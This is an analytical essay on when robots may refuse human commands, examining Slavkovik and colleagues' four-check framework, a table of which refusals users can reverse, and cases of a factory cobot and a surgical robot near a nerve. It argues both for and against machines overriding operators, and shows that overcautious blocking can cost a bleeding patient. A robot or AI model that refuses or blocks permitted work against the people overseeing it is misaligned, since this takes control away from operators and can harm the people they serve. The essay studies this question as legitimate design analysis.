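Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a robot check whether a command is feasible, safe, consistent with norms such as laws and ethics, and efficient, in that order. If someone asks a household robot for a sandwich and there is no food, the request fails the first check. A robot guide dog refuses on safety grounds if its owner says "go" while a driver is running a red light. An order to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street fails the norms check. An order to clean up a spill fails the efficiency check if another robot is already due to do it.

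The robot would not run these checks on every command, which would slow it down. It might start them only when a command interrupts another task or the battery is low, for instance. If it refuses, it gives its reasons, and the user can object and make it reconsider. Whether the user can force it to obey depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|
| Not feasible | No |
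| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

To reverse a robot's refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and must accept liability for the result. If the robot refused because the command would break a norm, reversing the refusal also requires a dialogue, and the user must understand that the robot will break the norm if it obeys.

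The most important distinction in the table is between risks to the user and risks to others. Operators may accept danger to themselves but may not impose it on bystanders, because bystanders have no comparable chance to consent or object. The order of the checks supports this distinction. The robot considers safety before the law, so it rejects an illegal U-turn into oncoming traffic as unsafe, and the passenger cannot insist on it. However, the table protects bystanders less well from harm that is not physical. In one of the paper's examples, the robot refuses an order to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The table treats refusals on moral grounds as reversible, even though the recipients have not consented either.

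Accepting liability does not make a command safer. If the robot was defective, the manufacturer would still be liable to an injured person under product liability law. Accepting liability could also turn the operator into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since a surgeon with seconds to act may accept liability for a problem the robot caused.

The paper also gives conflicting answers on whether users can overrule a robot that refuses a command for their own safety. In discussing their examples, Slavkovik and colleagues write that the operator should have no choice if obeying would cause direct serious harm to the user or someone else, and they apply this to the owner of the robot guide dog at the crossing. Later they argue that a refusal that protects the person giving the command should be reversible, which would let the owner overrule the robot. The table follows this second view.

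Designers could require that the user know about the specific danger. The owner who says "go" has not accepted the risk of being hit, because he does not know about the car. Slavkovik and colleagues require this kind of understanding for breaking norms, and Alt's proposal that an override acknowledge the hazard is similar. This requirement would still allow an informed owner to order the robot into traffic, so designers would also have to decide whether some harms are too severe and too certain for anyone to accept.

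### Where the patient fits

As an example of a risk to the user, Slavkovik and colleagues mention a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary. But the patient bears that risk, and the patient is neither the operator nor a bystander.

Treating a surgical patient as either the robot's user or a bystander seems wrong. The first rule would let the surgeon accept any risk on the patient's behalf, and the second would stop the surgeon from ever reversing a safety refusal, even to save the patient's life. A patient may die if the robot refuses to move, whereas a worker with a hand in a robot cell gains nothing if the robot restarts. The patient has also agreed to the operation and to rely on the surgeon's judgement, though not to every movement.

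Patients therefore seem to need their own category, in which the surgeon may reverse the robot's refusal for the patient's benefit but not for reasons such as finishing sooner. The robot could not verify the surgeon's motive at the time, but colleagues could use the record to review the decision afterwards.

### A cobot and a colleague's hand

Suppose a cobot has stopped because a worker reached into its cell to straighten a part. The operator, at a panel on the other side, cannot see the worker's hand and orders the cobot to resume.

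The command is feasible but unsafe, because a sensor detects the hand. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, the operator cannot reverse the refusal because the danger is to someone else. The Machinery Regulation leads to the same result, because the operator cannot check the danger zone from the panel.

The arm is already still, so there is time to show the operator where the hand is. A safety filter might find a small movement that avoids the hand, but the worker would not expect the arm to move, and predictability matters more here than staying close to the command. Standing still is the right fallback unless the arm has trapped the hand, in which case it should release the pressure so the worker can get free.

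Once the hand is out, the robot should discard the old command and wait for a new one, because the worker may reach in again and the operator may no longer be looking. The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no hazard. An automatic restart could suit an ordinary protective stop, which workers expect to end when they step back.

The sensor may be wrong, perhaps because someone left a glove on the clamp. The operator then has to walk over and remove the glove, which takes about a minute. If the sensor is broken, a technician can use the regulation's special mode for working with a protective device disabled. In that mode, the arm moves only while the technician holds down a control.

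If the worker calls out that he doesn't mind the arm moving, the robot should still refuse. It is better to give him an enabling switch, so that he controls the risk himself instead of relying on the operator. The factory should also use the robot's records. If operators at one panel often try to start the robot while someone is inside, the factory could move the panel somewhere with a better view.

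### A surgeon, a boundary and a bleeding vessel

Suppose a surgeon at a console is removing a tumour close to a nerve, and the team has marked a boundary around the nerve. A vessel beyond the boundary starts to bleed, and the surgeon moves a clamp toward it.

A tone sounds as the clamp approaches the boundary, and the screen shows the distance to the nerve. The robot slows only movement toward the nerve. This gives the surgeon time to reconsider, but she keeps going.

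The earlier rule for when to block a command assumed that a justified block costs nothing. That is not true here, because the patient keeps bleeding whether or not the clamp would have damaged the nerve. Let B be the harm from the extra bleeding, H the harm from a nerve injury and p the probability of that injury. Blocking is better only if:

p × H > B

If the bleeding would do 100 units of harm and a nerve injury 40, the robot should not block the clamp even if the injury is certain. But if the surgeon can reach the vessel by another safe route and the delay does only 10 units of harm, blocking is better once the probability of injury exceeds 25%. Refusing is therefore much easier to justify when the robot can show the surgeon a safe alternative. These numbers are invented, and a real robot would struggle to estimate any of them. Mirsky notes that the ethical sensitivity of fields such as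 surgery encourages designers to make machines err on the side of compliance.

The surgeon should be able to reverse the intervention quickly but not by accident, for example by holding down a pedal. The pedal would suspend only this boundary and keep the clamp moving slowly. This design is adapted from the machinery rule for work with a protective device disabled, although surgical robots fall under medical device law. The surgeon has already logged in, so the robot needs no further proof of her authority. Asking her to accept liability then would only delay her.

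If the surgeon's foot slips off the pedal while the clamp is inside the boundary, the robot should keep the clamp closed, resist movement further in and let her withdraw. It should not push the clamp out, because that could tear the vessel. The boundary returns in full once the clamp is outside. Surgeons would need to train for this sequence, since an unexpected force during a haemorrhage could cause another error.

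Afterwards, the hospital can compare the surgeon's command, the use of the pedal and the video to help judge whether the team drew the boundary in the wrong place or the surgeon overlooked a safer route. It could also check whether surgeons had started to hold the pedal down throughout every operation, which would make the boundary useless.

### Where the four positions agree

The four positions lead to the same decision about the cobot but not about the clamp:

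| Position | Restart with a hand in the cell | Cross the boundary to stop bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has the last word | Refuse | Warn and resist, then obey |
| Fixed limits | Refuse | Block if the boundary is a hard limit |
| Shared control | Refuse | Resist more strongly near the nerve, but usually yield to a firm push |
| The robot judges commands | Refuse | Compare the risks, suggest another route, and refuse if the harm seems greater than the benefit |

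Even people who think the operator should have the last word can accept the robot's refusal in the factory example, because they want operators to have authority over their own tasks, not to endanger a colleague's hand. All four positions are also compatible with robots that warn early, give reasons that can be checked, have suitable fallbacks and keep good records.

Supporters of fixed limits want only a few hard limits, so they can avoid much of the disagreement about surgery by using a soft limit near the nerve. Supporters of robots that judge commands still have to decide whether an informed surgeon can overrule the robot. If she can, the main difference between their robot and one that leaves her the final decision is the quality of its advice. Otherwise, a robot with a wrong map or a poor estimate of the bleeding could keep the clamp away from the vessel while the patient loses blood.
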